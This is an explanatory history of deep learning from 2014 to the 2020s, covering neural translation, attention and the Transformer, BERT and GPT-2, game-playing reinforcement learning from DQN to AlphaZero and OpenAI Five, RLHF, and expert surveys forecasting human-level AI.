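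Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, used two LSTMs to translate from English to French. The encoder converted the whole English sentence into 8,000 numbers. The decoder used those numbers to produce the French one word at a time, with each new word depending on the ones before. The two sentences could differ in length and word order. A single training process adjusted both LSTMs, while the leading systems of the time, called phrase-based, had many separate parts that engineers tuned one by one.

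Translation researchers score systems with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100. As *Attention Mechanism and Context Modeling System for Text Mining Machine Translation* (2024) explains, it measures how many of the short word sequences in a machine's translation also occur in a human one, with a penalty for translations that are too short. An average of five networks scored 34.8, ahead of a phrase-based baseline at 33.3. A single network scored only 30.6. Reversing the order of the English input words, which puts the first words of the two sentences close together, had raised its score from about 26.

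The best system on that test scored 37.0 and was not a pure neural network. Sutskever and colleagues reported this openly, but *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) stated that the LSTMs had matched the best published non-neural results. That claim was premature, though only by a year or two. Neubig's *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) still introduced the methods to students as "new and powerful", and by then neural systems held the records.

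### Attention

The encoder has to fit every sentence, long or short, into the same number of values. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this fixed length was a bottleneck. One of their test sentences said that a doctor may admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker". A network without attention translated the beginning correctly but ended with a phrase about the state of his health.

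An English-to-French translation model with attention keeps a vector for every word of the English sentence. Before producing each French word, the decoder scores how relevant each English word is and averages the vectors, weighted by those scores. When models with and without attention were trained on the same sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8. Training the attention model for longer raised it to 28.5.

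That score was still well below the phrase-based system's 33.3. The networks' vocabulary covered only the 30,000 most common words in each language. On sentences containing only those words, the networks scored slightly higher than the phrase-based system, 36.2 to 35.6. Bahdanau and colleagues' claim to have matched phrase-based translation holds only for those easier sentences. Sutskever and colleagues had little trouble with long sentences despite the bottleneck, perhaps because they reversed the input and stored each sentence in eight times as many numbers.

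Later systems mostly used a simpler version of attention. The network multiplies each word's vector by three sets of learned weights to get three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The output is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of the words, and d is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. Dividing by √d stops these from growing with the length of the vectors, which would leave the softmax with gradients close to zero.

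In the three words "river bank flooded", the query for "bank" might be (1, 0, 2, 1). Each key has four numbers, so √d is 2.

| Word | Key | Dot product with the query | Divided by 2 | Weight after softmax | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (2, 0) |
| bank | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (0, 2) |
| flooded | (2, 1, −1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |

To get the weights, the softmax raises e to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each by their total of 11.11. The new vector for "bank" is then 0.665 × (2, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 2) + 0.090 × (1, 1) = (1.42, 0.58). Two-thirds of the weight is on "river", so the vector for "bank" now depends on the words around it, unlike a plain word vector.

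This example is self-attention, in which the words of one sentence attend to each other. When a decoder attends to the source sentence, the query comes from the translation so far, and the keys and values come from the source.

### The Transformer

By 2017 most strong translation systems combined attention with a recurrent network. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) removed the recurrent network. Their Transformer has an encoder and a decoder of six layers each. Every layer applies self-attention, then a small ordinary network to each position separately, with a residual connection around each step. The decoder layers also attend to the encoder's output. Each layer runs eight sets of attention, called heads, in parallel, because a single weighted average blurs different relationships. With only one head, the translation score fell by 0.9 BLEU.

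The Transformer made it possible to process all the words of a sentence in parallel during training. A recurrent network must finish the forty-ninth word before it can start the fiftieth, which leaves most of a graphics card's thousands of arithmetic units idle. In self-attention, no position needs another position's result from the same layer, so one large matrix multiplication can handle the whole sentence, and graphics cards do this well. The decoder can train in the same way because the correct translation is already known. A mask sets the weights on later words to zero, so each prediction depends only on earlier ones. When translating new text, the Transformer still has to produce one word at a time.

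Self-attention also connects any two words in one step, however long the sentence, so the network can learn links between distant words more easily. But it has to compare every word with every other, so the arithmetic grows quickly with length. With vectors of 512 numbers, a self-attention layer needs about a tenth of the arithmetic of a recurrent layer for a 50-word sentence, but about ten times as much for a 5,000-word text. Attention also ignores word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of numbers to each word's vector to mark its position.

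On English to German, the Transformer scored 28.4 BLEU, two points above the previous best, after three and a half days on eight graphics cards and with much less training compute than its rivals. The English to French test was the one that the LSTM and attention papers had used in 2014:

| System | Networks averaged | BLEU, English to French |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based baseline, 2014 | None | 33.3 |
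| Best competition system, 2014 | Not a pure neural network | 37.0 |
| LSTMs, Sutskever and colleagues, 2014 | 1 | 30.6 |
| LSTMs, Sutskever and colleagues, 2014 | 5 | 34.8 |
| Recurrent network with attention, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2014 | 1 | 28.5 |
| Google's LSTM system with attention, 2016 | 1 | 39.9 |
| Google's LSTM system with attention, 2016 | Several | 41.2 |
| Transformer, Vaswani and colleagues, 2017 | 1 | 41.8 |

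The later systems trained on more text, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of their design, but it does show that most of the gain in neural translation between 2014 and 2017 came before the Transformer. The last figure is uncertain because the Transformer paper gives 41.8 in its abstract and results table but 41.0 in the discussion. The lower number would put the Transformer just behind the best averaged system of the time. *Machine Translation of Novels in the Age of Transformer* (2020) reported a similar pattern in 12 novels, where the Transformer's BLEU score was 14.5% higher than that of phrase-based translation but only 3.3% higher than that of a recurrent network.

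The Transformer was introduced in a paper on translation, and as a translation system it was a good but not extraordinary advance. Vaswani and colleagues tested it on one other task, working out the grammatical structure of English sentences, and planned to try images, audio and video. Researchers adopted it quickly, and 16 months later Devlin and colleagues omitted a full description because Transformers had become so common. Yet the speed benchmark in *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) still listed it under translation, next to an LSTM system. The Transformer mattered more for making it practical to train much larger networks on much more text, which BLEU translation scores did not measure.

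### Pretraining on raw text

Most language tasks had too little labelled data to train a large network. A standard test of whether one sentence follows from another had only 2,500 training examples. But raw text was nearly unlimited, and a network could learn from it without labels by predicting parts that had been hidden. In 2018 several groups pretrained whole networks this way, rather than just word vectors, and then adapted them to particular tasks.

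OpenAI's GPT, a Transformer from 2018, learned to predict the next word, so each position could draw only on the words to its left. Google's BERT also used the words to the right. A network given the whole sentence could copy the word it was supposed to predict, so Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the words at random as targets and replaced 80% of these with a blank. Because blanks would never occur in real use, they replaced another 10% of the targets with random words and left the last 10% unchanged. BERT also learned to predict whether one sentence had followed another in the original text. It trained on 3.3 billion words from Wikipedia and a collection of books.

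To adapt BERT to a task, researchers added one output layer and fine-tuned all the weights on labelled examples, which took at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors. The larger version, with 340 million weights, set records on eleven tasks. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, it scored 80.5 against GPT's 72.8. On the test with 2,500 examples, its accuracy was 70%, compared with 56% for GPT and 62% for the best earlier system. A smaller BERT, about the size of GPT, also clearly outscored GPT, so size alone did not explain the gain. But unlike GPT, BERT had trained on Wikipedia as well as books, so its use of context on both sides of a word may not explain the whole gain either.

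GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, returned to predicting the next word, without fine-tuning. It had 1.5 billion weights and trained on 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) reasoned that such pages contain natural examples of many tasks, such as a French phrase followed by its English translation. They therefore expected that a network that predicts text well enough should learn the tasks too.

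GPT-2 did well on tests of text prediction, beating the previous record on seven of eight data sets without training on any of them. One test was to predict the last word of a passage. GPT-2 got 52.7% right, and 63.2% once the researchers ruled out common function words as answers. The previous record was 59.2%, and people score above 95%.

Results on other tasks were mixed. When GPT-2 answered questions about a passage, it matched or beat three of four baseline systems that had trained on more than 127,000 labelled examples. It also set a record of 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a small common-sense test with ambiguous sentences, where people score above 92%. On three other tasks it did badly:

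- **Summaries:** When the researchers added "TL;DR:" after a news article, GPT-2 wrote a summary that scored barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article.
- **Translation:** It scored 5 BLEU from English to French, although the researchers had tried to remove all non-English pages from its training text.
- **Factual questions:** It answered 4.1% correctly, while systems that could look up documents managed 30 to 50%.

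Radford and colleagues called these abilities far from usable. They also found that GPT-2 answered 5.3 times as many factual questions correctly as the smallest of their four models, which had 117 million weights. Even GPT-2, they found, had not yet learned all it could from its training text. Both findings suggested that larger models would do better.

Public attention went mostly to the text GPT-2 wrote. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the model could stay coherent for a page or more and produced a reasonable sample about half the time on familiar topics, though it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI withheld the full model for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, and called the decision an experiment.

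Researchers disagreed sharply over whether OpenAI should release the full GPT-2 model. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* reported that people were calling the wave of pretrained models the "Imagenet moment" of language processing, and urged OpenAI to release GPT-2. A second article in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, defended the decision to withhold it, arguing that fake text had never been so easy to produce. OpenAI published the full model later in 2019, after other groups had released larger ones.

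## How did neural networks master games, and what did that suggest?

The image and language networks of the 2010s learned from data that already existed, such as labelled photographs and web pages. A program that learns a game by playing it has no correct moves to copy, so it has to learn by trial and error from rewards such as points or wins, which is called reinforcement learning. The hard part is working out which actions earned a reward, because the reward may come thousands of steps later.

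### The Q-learning update

Q-learning, a method from around 1990, keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), for every state s of the game and every action a. This is the total future reward the program can expect if it takes action a and then plays as well as possible. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount, γ, slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. When the program takes an action, receives a reward r and reaches a new state s′, it updates the estimate:

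new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any action in the new state.

Suppose a corridor has two squares, A and B. Stepping right from A leads to B and earns nothing, while stepping right from B ends the game and earns 10 points. With a learning rate of 0.5, a discount of 0.9 and all estimates starting at zero, three walks along the corridor give these estimates:

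| Walk | Stepping right from A | Stepping right from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |

On the first walk the estimate for A stays at zero, because the estimate for B is still zero when A is updated. On the second it rises to 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0) = 2.25. With more walks the estimates approach 9 for A and 10 for B, so A gains value from the later reward even though it earns no points itself.

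### The Atari player

A table of estimates is enough for a corridor, but a video game has too many possible screens for a table. A neural network can estimate Q instead. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the early 1990s, had reached a superhuman level with a similar approach. Attempts to repeat this in chess and Go were less successful, and researchers found that a network's estimates could grow without limit during Q-learning. Most of the field turned to simpler linear methods.

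Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) returned to neural networks in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They worked at DeepMind, a London company that Google bought the following year. Their deep Q-network (DQN) took in the last four screens of an Atari game, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. It had two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer of 256 units and one output for each joystick action, which estimated the future reward from taking that action. The training target was r + γ × max Q(s′, a′), the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the best next action, and gradient descent reduced the squared error between the network's estimate and this target.

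Consecutive screens are almost identical, which makes them poor training examples. Mnih and colleagues therefore stored the last million steps of play and trained on random samples from them, a technique called experience replay. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, performance got much worse without it. A later version also calculated its target answers with an older copy of the network, so that they didn't shift with every change to the weights.

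The table gives average scores on the seven games in the 2013 paper. The human scores are medians after about two hours of play on each game.

| Game | Random play | Best earlier method tested the same way | DQN | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
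| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat the human player on three games and was far behind on three others, which call for longer-term strategies. The researchers used the same design and settings for every game, except that the program chose an action every third frame in Space Invaders instead of every fourth. The game's lasers blinked in step with the four-frame interval, which made them invisible to the program.

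In 2015 DeepMind published the improved version of DQN in *Nature*, with results on 49 games. The paper scaled scores so that random play was 0% and a professional games tester was 100%. On Breakout, random play scored 1.7, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2, so DQN's result was (401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7), or 1,327%. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) lists DQN's results game by game. DQN matched or beat the tester on 23 of the 49 games, and its results ranged from 2,539% on Video Pinball to 0% on Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must complete a long series of moves before scoring any points. Random exploration almost never gets that far, so Q-learning has no reward to pass back.

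A few huge scores can make the average misleading. *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2019) gives DQN a mean of 228% across 57 games but a median of 79%. Scores also depended on where play began. When games started from positions that human players reached, DQN matched or beat the human score on only 14 of the 49 games, and its result on Tutankham fell from 112% to 16%. Some of the networks had probably learned a routine that worked from the usual starting position rather than how to play the game in general.

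Later methods closed most of these gaps. The median reached 211% by 2017. Two groups completed the first level of Montezuma's Revenge using human demonstrations, in one case YouTube videos. *Learning to Play* (2026) dates success on all 57 games to 2020.

### How AlphaGo worked

Go was a much harder problem because of the number of possible games. A player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, which gives roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences, compared with about 10¹²³ in chess. Position is also hard to judge in Go, so the search methods that had worked in chess did badly. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, described how DeepMind's AlphaGo used one kind of network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. Training had three stages:

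1. **Human games:** A policy network with 13 layers learned to predict the next move in 30 million positions from an online Go server. It was right 57.0% of the time on new positions, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. A much simpler policy was right only 24.2% of the time, but it took 2 microseconds per move instead of 3 milliseconds.
2. **Self-play:** A copy of the policy network played against earlier versions of itself. After a win, training made all its moves in that game more likely, and after a loss less likely. The new network won more than 80% of its games against the original.
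3. **Position judgement:** A value network learned to predict the winner from a single position. Trained on complete human games, it overfitted, with an error of 0.19 on the training set and 0.37 on the test set, because neighbouring positions in a game are almost the same and share a result. DeepMind therefore generated 30 million new positions, each from a different game of self-play. The errors were then 0.226 and 0.234.

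To choose a move, AlphaGo combined the networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many imagined continuations from the current position. At each step of a continuation it picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P / (1 + N),

where Q is now the average result of earlier continuations through that move, P is the policy network's probability for it, N is the number of times the search has already tried it, and c controls how much the search explores. Take c as 1, and suppose one move has an average of 0.50, a probability of 0.4 and nine visits, while another has 0.45, 0.3 and one visit. They score 0.54 and 0.60, so the search tries the second move next. If that move turns out badly, its average falls and its bonus shrinks.

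AlphaGo scored the position at the end of each continuation by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game played to the finish by the simple policy. It then used this score to update the averages of all the moves that led to that position. After many continuations, it played the move it had tried most often. The policy network trained only on human games worked better in this search than the stronger self-play version, perhaps because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

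AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, points out that Fan won two of five informal games with less time per move. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, 4–1. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) takes May 2017 as a reasonable date for when AI reached the level of the best human players.

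### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, replaced the two kinds of network with one that gave both move probabilities, p, and a prediction of the winner, v. It started with random weights and played against itself, with a search of 1,600 continuations before each move. The search usually found better moves than the network alone, so its results could serve as training targets. If the network gave a move a probability of 20% and the search spent 60% of its visits on it, training pushed the network's figure up towards 60%. The loss was

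(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the actual result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and π is the share of visits each move received. Better predictions made the search stronger, which in turn provided better targets.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

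Besides dropping the human games, AlphaGo Zero switched to residual connections, the design behind the 2015 ImageNet winner, and combined the two networks. The residual connections added more than 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, and combining the networks added about 600 more. Search was even more important. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it.

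Two months later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied almost the same method to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero started from random play in each game and played 100-game matches against a leading program:

| Game | Self-play games in training | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
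|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | 60 | 0 | 40 |

In chess, AlphaZero considered 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish 70 million, so AlphaZero's network must have been much better than Stockfish at choosing which positions to examine. It overtook Stockfish after only four hours of training, but DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors to generate the training games, work that would have taken one of them more than two years.

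### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

In board games, both players see everything and take turns. In Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five, most of the map is hidden, a match takes about 20,000 decisions, and each decision has thousands of options. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) described OpenAI Five, which used five copies of an LSTM network with 159 million weights. OpenAI trained the network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method that makes successful actions more likely but limits how far each update can change the network's behaviour.

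OpenAI Five trained for ten months, mostly against itself, and played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota 2, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025). In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play against it, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. That figure includes 3,140 games that the human teams abandoned, but OpenAI Five won 99% of the rest.

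The win was impressive, though it came in a simplified version of the game. OpenAI Five could handle only 17 of the 117 characters, and its purchases followed hand-written rules. It received the state of the game all at once, as about 16,000 numbers instead of pixels, whereas a person has to click around the map to see it all. Researchers also designed extra rewards for things like collecting resources, and Berner and colleagues considered these rewards important for successful training.

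DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, another game with a hidden map. It beat the professional player MaNa 5–0 in December 2018, and a later version ranked above 99.8% of active players in 2019. AlphaStar learned to imitate human games before playing against versions of itself, so human examples were still useful in a harder game two years after AlphaGo Zero.

### From games to general intelligence

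These results led many people to think that if a program needed only a simulator, a score and enough computing power, then richer simulators might eventually produce general intelligence. One learning method had worked on dozens of Atari games, and another on three board games, with almost no knowledge specific to each game. More computing power kept helping, and scores rose on 41 of 49 games when DeepMind spread DQN's training over many machines. Self-play also produced unlimited training data, so human skill no longer limited how well programs could play.

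The papers from DeepMind and OpenAI were more cautious, but they also suggested that success in games could lead to progress elsewhere. The 2016 AlphaGo paper concluded that the result gave "hope" for human-level performance in other domains that had seemed intractable. Berner and colleagues presented games as stepping stones towards real-world problems.

There were good reasons for doubt at the time. AlphaZero had perfect knowledge of the rules, so its search could work out exactly where any series of moves would lead. Nobody has an equally exact simulator for running a company or treating a patient. *From Chess and Atari to StarCraft and Beyond* (2020) describes a trend towards programs that learn their own model of a game and plan with it. This partly answers the objection, but such programs still need somewhere to practise, and in the real world practice can be slow and mistakes harmful.

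AlphaZero also practiced far more than people need to. Someone who played ten games of chess a day for 50 years would play about 180,000, while AlphaZero played 44 million. This matters little when games are very easy to simulate, but it rules out learning the same way from real patients or customers.

The most serious objection was that skill in one game did not transfer to another. DeepMind trained a separate network for each Atari game, and AlphaZero's chess network could not play Go. In 2016 Brundage described progress up to then as "general approaches for building narrow systems" rather than general approaches for building general systems. A method can work on a hundred tasks even if each program it produces can do only one of them. Brundage thought that transfer between tasks had not yet seen a breakthrough comparable to AlphaGo.

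Brundage also questioned how much AlphaGo's success owed to a general method. AlphaGo's largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics cards, and its team had 15 to 20 people, including some experts in computer Go. He said two results would make him think the methods were more general: comparable play from self-play alone, and superhuman play in other games with the same kinds of network. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero achieved both by the end of 2017. These results were strong evidence that the method was general, although each trained program could still play only one game.

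### Where game-trained reinforcement learning led

The approach carried over best to problems that researchers could turn into games. In 2022, for example, DeepMind treated the search for faster ways to multiply matrices as a single-player game, and a program based on AlphaZero found some. OpenAI also used the training system behind OpenAI Five for robotic manipulation.

Reinforcement learning has been most widely used to train language models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) covers this development, from Q-learning and DQN to reasoning models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The language model then writes new answers, and reinforcement learning makes those the reward model scores highly more likely. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind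 tested an early version on Atari games and simulated robots in 2017. In 2022, OpenAI used the method to train the first version of ChatGPT, with PPO, the algorithm it had used to train OpenAI Five.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also learn from tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems and programs with tests. A correct answer plays the same role as a win in Go, so the model can practise on a huge number of problems without a person judging each attempt.

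Reinforcement learning therefore did become part of building more general systems, but not in the way the games had suggested. Language models get most of their breadth from pretraining on human text, and reinforcement learning then improves how they use what they learned. This makes them more like the original AlphaGo, which started from human games, than like AlphaGo Zero.

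## How fast did researchers think the field was moving, and how did they revise that view?

About seven weeks after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, Katja Grace and John Salvatier began asking machine-learning researchers how fast their field was moving and when machines would outperform people at everything. They worked at AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, and published the main results with three colleagues in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). AI Impacts has since repeated the survey three times, and another group ran a variant in 2019. The surveys show what researchers thought during the boom and how their views changed afterwards.

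### The 2016 survey and its question about pace

The team wrote to 1,634 people who had published at the NIPS or ICML conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21%) replied. The survey took about 12 minutes. The invitation email left out the topic to reduce the chance that people with strong views about the future of AI would be overrepresented in the replies.

Grace and her colleagues compared the respondents with 399 people who had not replied and judged the differences small, though respondents averaged 8.6 years in the field and non-respondents 11.1. Seniority made no clear difference to forecasts about the distant future, but it could have affected answers about pace, because people who joined during the boom had not worked in the field during the slow years before it.

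AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the wording of that question. Respondents named the area of AI they had worked in longest and said whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of their time in it. Most (67%) chose the second half, 10% chose the first, and the rest saw no difference.

The published paper took this as a sign that researchers thought machine learning as a whole had accelerated. That is a little more than the answers support, because the question was about each person's own area. People also tend to leave areas that have stalled, and those who had left the field altogether were not among the respondents.

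The median career was also only six years, so a typical respondent was comparing roughly 2010 to 2013 with 2013 to 2016. AlexNet and the breakthrough in speech recognition came in the first period, and ResNet, attention and AlphaGo in the second. The answers therefore show that progress seemed to be speeding up within the boom, but they give very little evidence of how the boom compared with the 1990s.

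Later surveys repeated the question. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) that 56% of respondents in 2022 said progress was faster in the second half of their careers, while 18% said the first half. In 2023 the figures were 60% and 17%. They conclude that AI progress accelerated over the respondents' careers. It may have, but a majority might also give this answer in any year, for instance because people notice less of the field's progress when they are new to it.

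The change between surveys is more informative, because such a habit should inflate each survey's figure by about the same amount. The majority was largest in 2016, and its fall to 56% in 2022 would be hard to attribute to chance even if only half of each sample had answered the question. Researchers seem to have had a stronger sense of acceleration in 2016 than in the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

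### How far away was human-level AI?

Researchers could think the field was moving fast and still see its goal as far off, so the team also asked them about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition required the technology to be feasible, but not adopted.

Each respondent gave three estimates, for example a 10% chance within 15 years, 50% within 40 and 90% within 100. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The averaged curve gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years, or by 2061, and a 10% chance within nine years.

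Some respondents were instead asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Their forecast reached even odds only after 122 years. The gap between the two forecasts makes little sense, because machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job. These respondents had first considered particular occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made full automation seem harder.

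A smaller change in wording also changed the forecasts. When AI Impacts asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 50%, the median answer was 40 years away. When it asked other respondents for the chance of HLMI within 40 years, the median answer was 30%. The published forecasts average the two versions because nobody knows which is more accurate.

Where respondents had taken their first degree made an even larger difference. Those who took it in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, and those who took it in North America expected it in 74. Yet more than half of all respondents thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical researcher about the date.

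The guesses varied so widely that a date like 2061 is best treated as a rough summary. It does show that most researchers did not expect general intelligence soon, even though two-thirds thought their area was speeding up.

The 2016 forecast was later than earlier ones. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050. On the most similar question in the 2016 survey, the median answer was 2057. AI Impacts found this surprising after several years of rapid progress. The definitions probably explain part of the difference, since Müller and Bostrom only required a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Even so, these surveys show no sign that the successes of 2012 to 2016 had made researchers as a group expect general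 intelligence sooner.

The team also asked what had driven the previous decade's progress. Respondents estimated how much less progress there would have been if one input had been weaker. The table gives the median answers from 2016 and from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

| Imagined change over the past decade | Progress lost, 2016 survey | Progress lost, 2022 survey |
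|---|---|---|
| Computing costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50% | 60% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |
| Half as much effort on training data | 40% | 50% |
| Half as much funding | 40% | 35% |
| Half as much research effort | 30% | 25% |

Only 59 to 71 people answered each of these questions in 2016, so the small shifts may be due to chance. But researchers in the middle of the boom already gave cheaper computing as much credit for progress as better algorithms.

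### What changed by 2019

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed the field again in late 2019, after the Transformer, AlphaZero, BERT and GPT-2, and reported the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They contacted 2,652 authors from the 2018 conferences, received 524 responses and could use 296 of them for the forecasts.

Researchers in this new sample gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Zhang and colleagues got 2058 when they applied the same statistical method to the 2016 answers, and they concluded that opinion had been stable.

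The 2019 definition was easier to meet, however. Machines had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, while in 2016 they had to do every task better and more cheaply. If respondents took this into account, they should have given an earlier date, so an unchanged date means they had become slightly more pessimistic. But people often react to small changes in wording and overlook large ones, and AI Impacts considers much of the 2019 data not directly comparable with its own.

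Zhang and colleagues also asked the 352 people from 2016 the original question again, and could match 49 people's answers across the two surveys. This group's date for even odds of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, so they had gone from expecting it in 46 years to expecting it in 57, three years later.

This is the most direct evidence on whether people who lived through the boom later thought they had been too optimistic, and it suggests they did. But it is weak evidence because, with only 49 respondents and widely scattered answers, the change was not statistically significant. A few respondents who gave very late dates could have produced much of it.

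For particular tasks, however, the 2019 sample expected 13 of 18 milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016, including a machine-written bestseller 25 years sooner. The 2019 question should have produced later dates, because it asked when someone would publicly achieve each milestone rather than when the milestone would become feasible.

Researchers had therefore noticed the advances in language and revised what they expected of specific systems, but they had not brought forward the date for general intelligence. Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between a person's milestone forecasts and their forecast for human-level intelligence. Many respondents seem to have treated the two as separate questions, and would not have seen even a machine-written bestseller as much progress towards human-level intelligence. This fits the second reading of the claim, that the gains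 were real but further from general ability than they seemed, except that these researchers had never thought general ability was close.

### The surveys of 2022, 2023 and 2024

AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey in the summer of 2022, with almost the same questions. In 2023 it expanded the survey to researchers from six publication venues, up from two. The table shows the years by which respondents to each survey gave even odds of HLMI and of the full automation of all occupations.

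| Survey | Responses | Response rate | HLMI | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

Researchers' forecast date for HLMI moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. It should have moved later if the second half of the 2010s had disappointed them, and earlier if the language models had surprised them, so the small change suggests that progress was about as fast as they had expected. The forecast for all occupations moved 28 years later, which could reflect disappointment, but that forecast is weak evidence because it is so distant and depends so much on wording.

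The large revision came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4 between the two surveys. The 2023 survey added researchers from four new venues, but their answers were similar to those from the original two, so the wider pool does not explain the change. The wording of the questions does not explain it either. In 2023, respondents asked for the year in which the chance of HLMI would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those asked for the chance by a given year put it 34 years away. Both figures were below the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

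A rough check gave a similar answer. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. If an area covers a fraction *f* of the distance in *t* years and continues at the same speed, the remaining time is

t × (1 − f) / f.

A researcher who thought their area had covered a fifth of the distance in the five years they had worked in it would have 5 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 20 years left. The median result of this calculation in 2023 was 19 years, close to the 24 years that respondents gave when asked directly about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The two estimates aren't independent, because they came from the same people, and the calculation ignores any acceleration.

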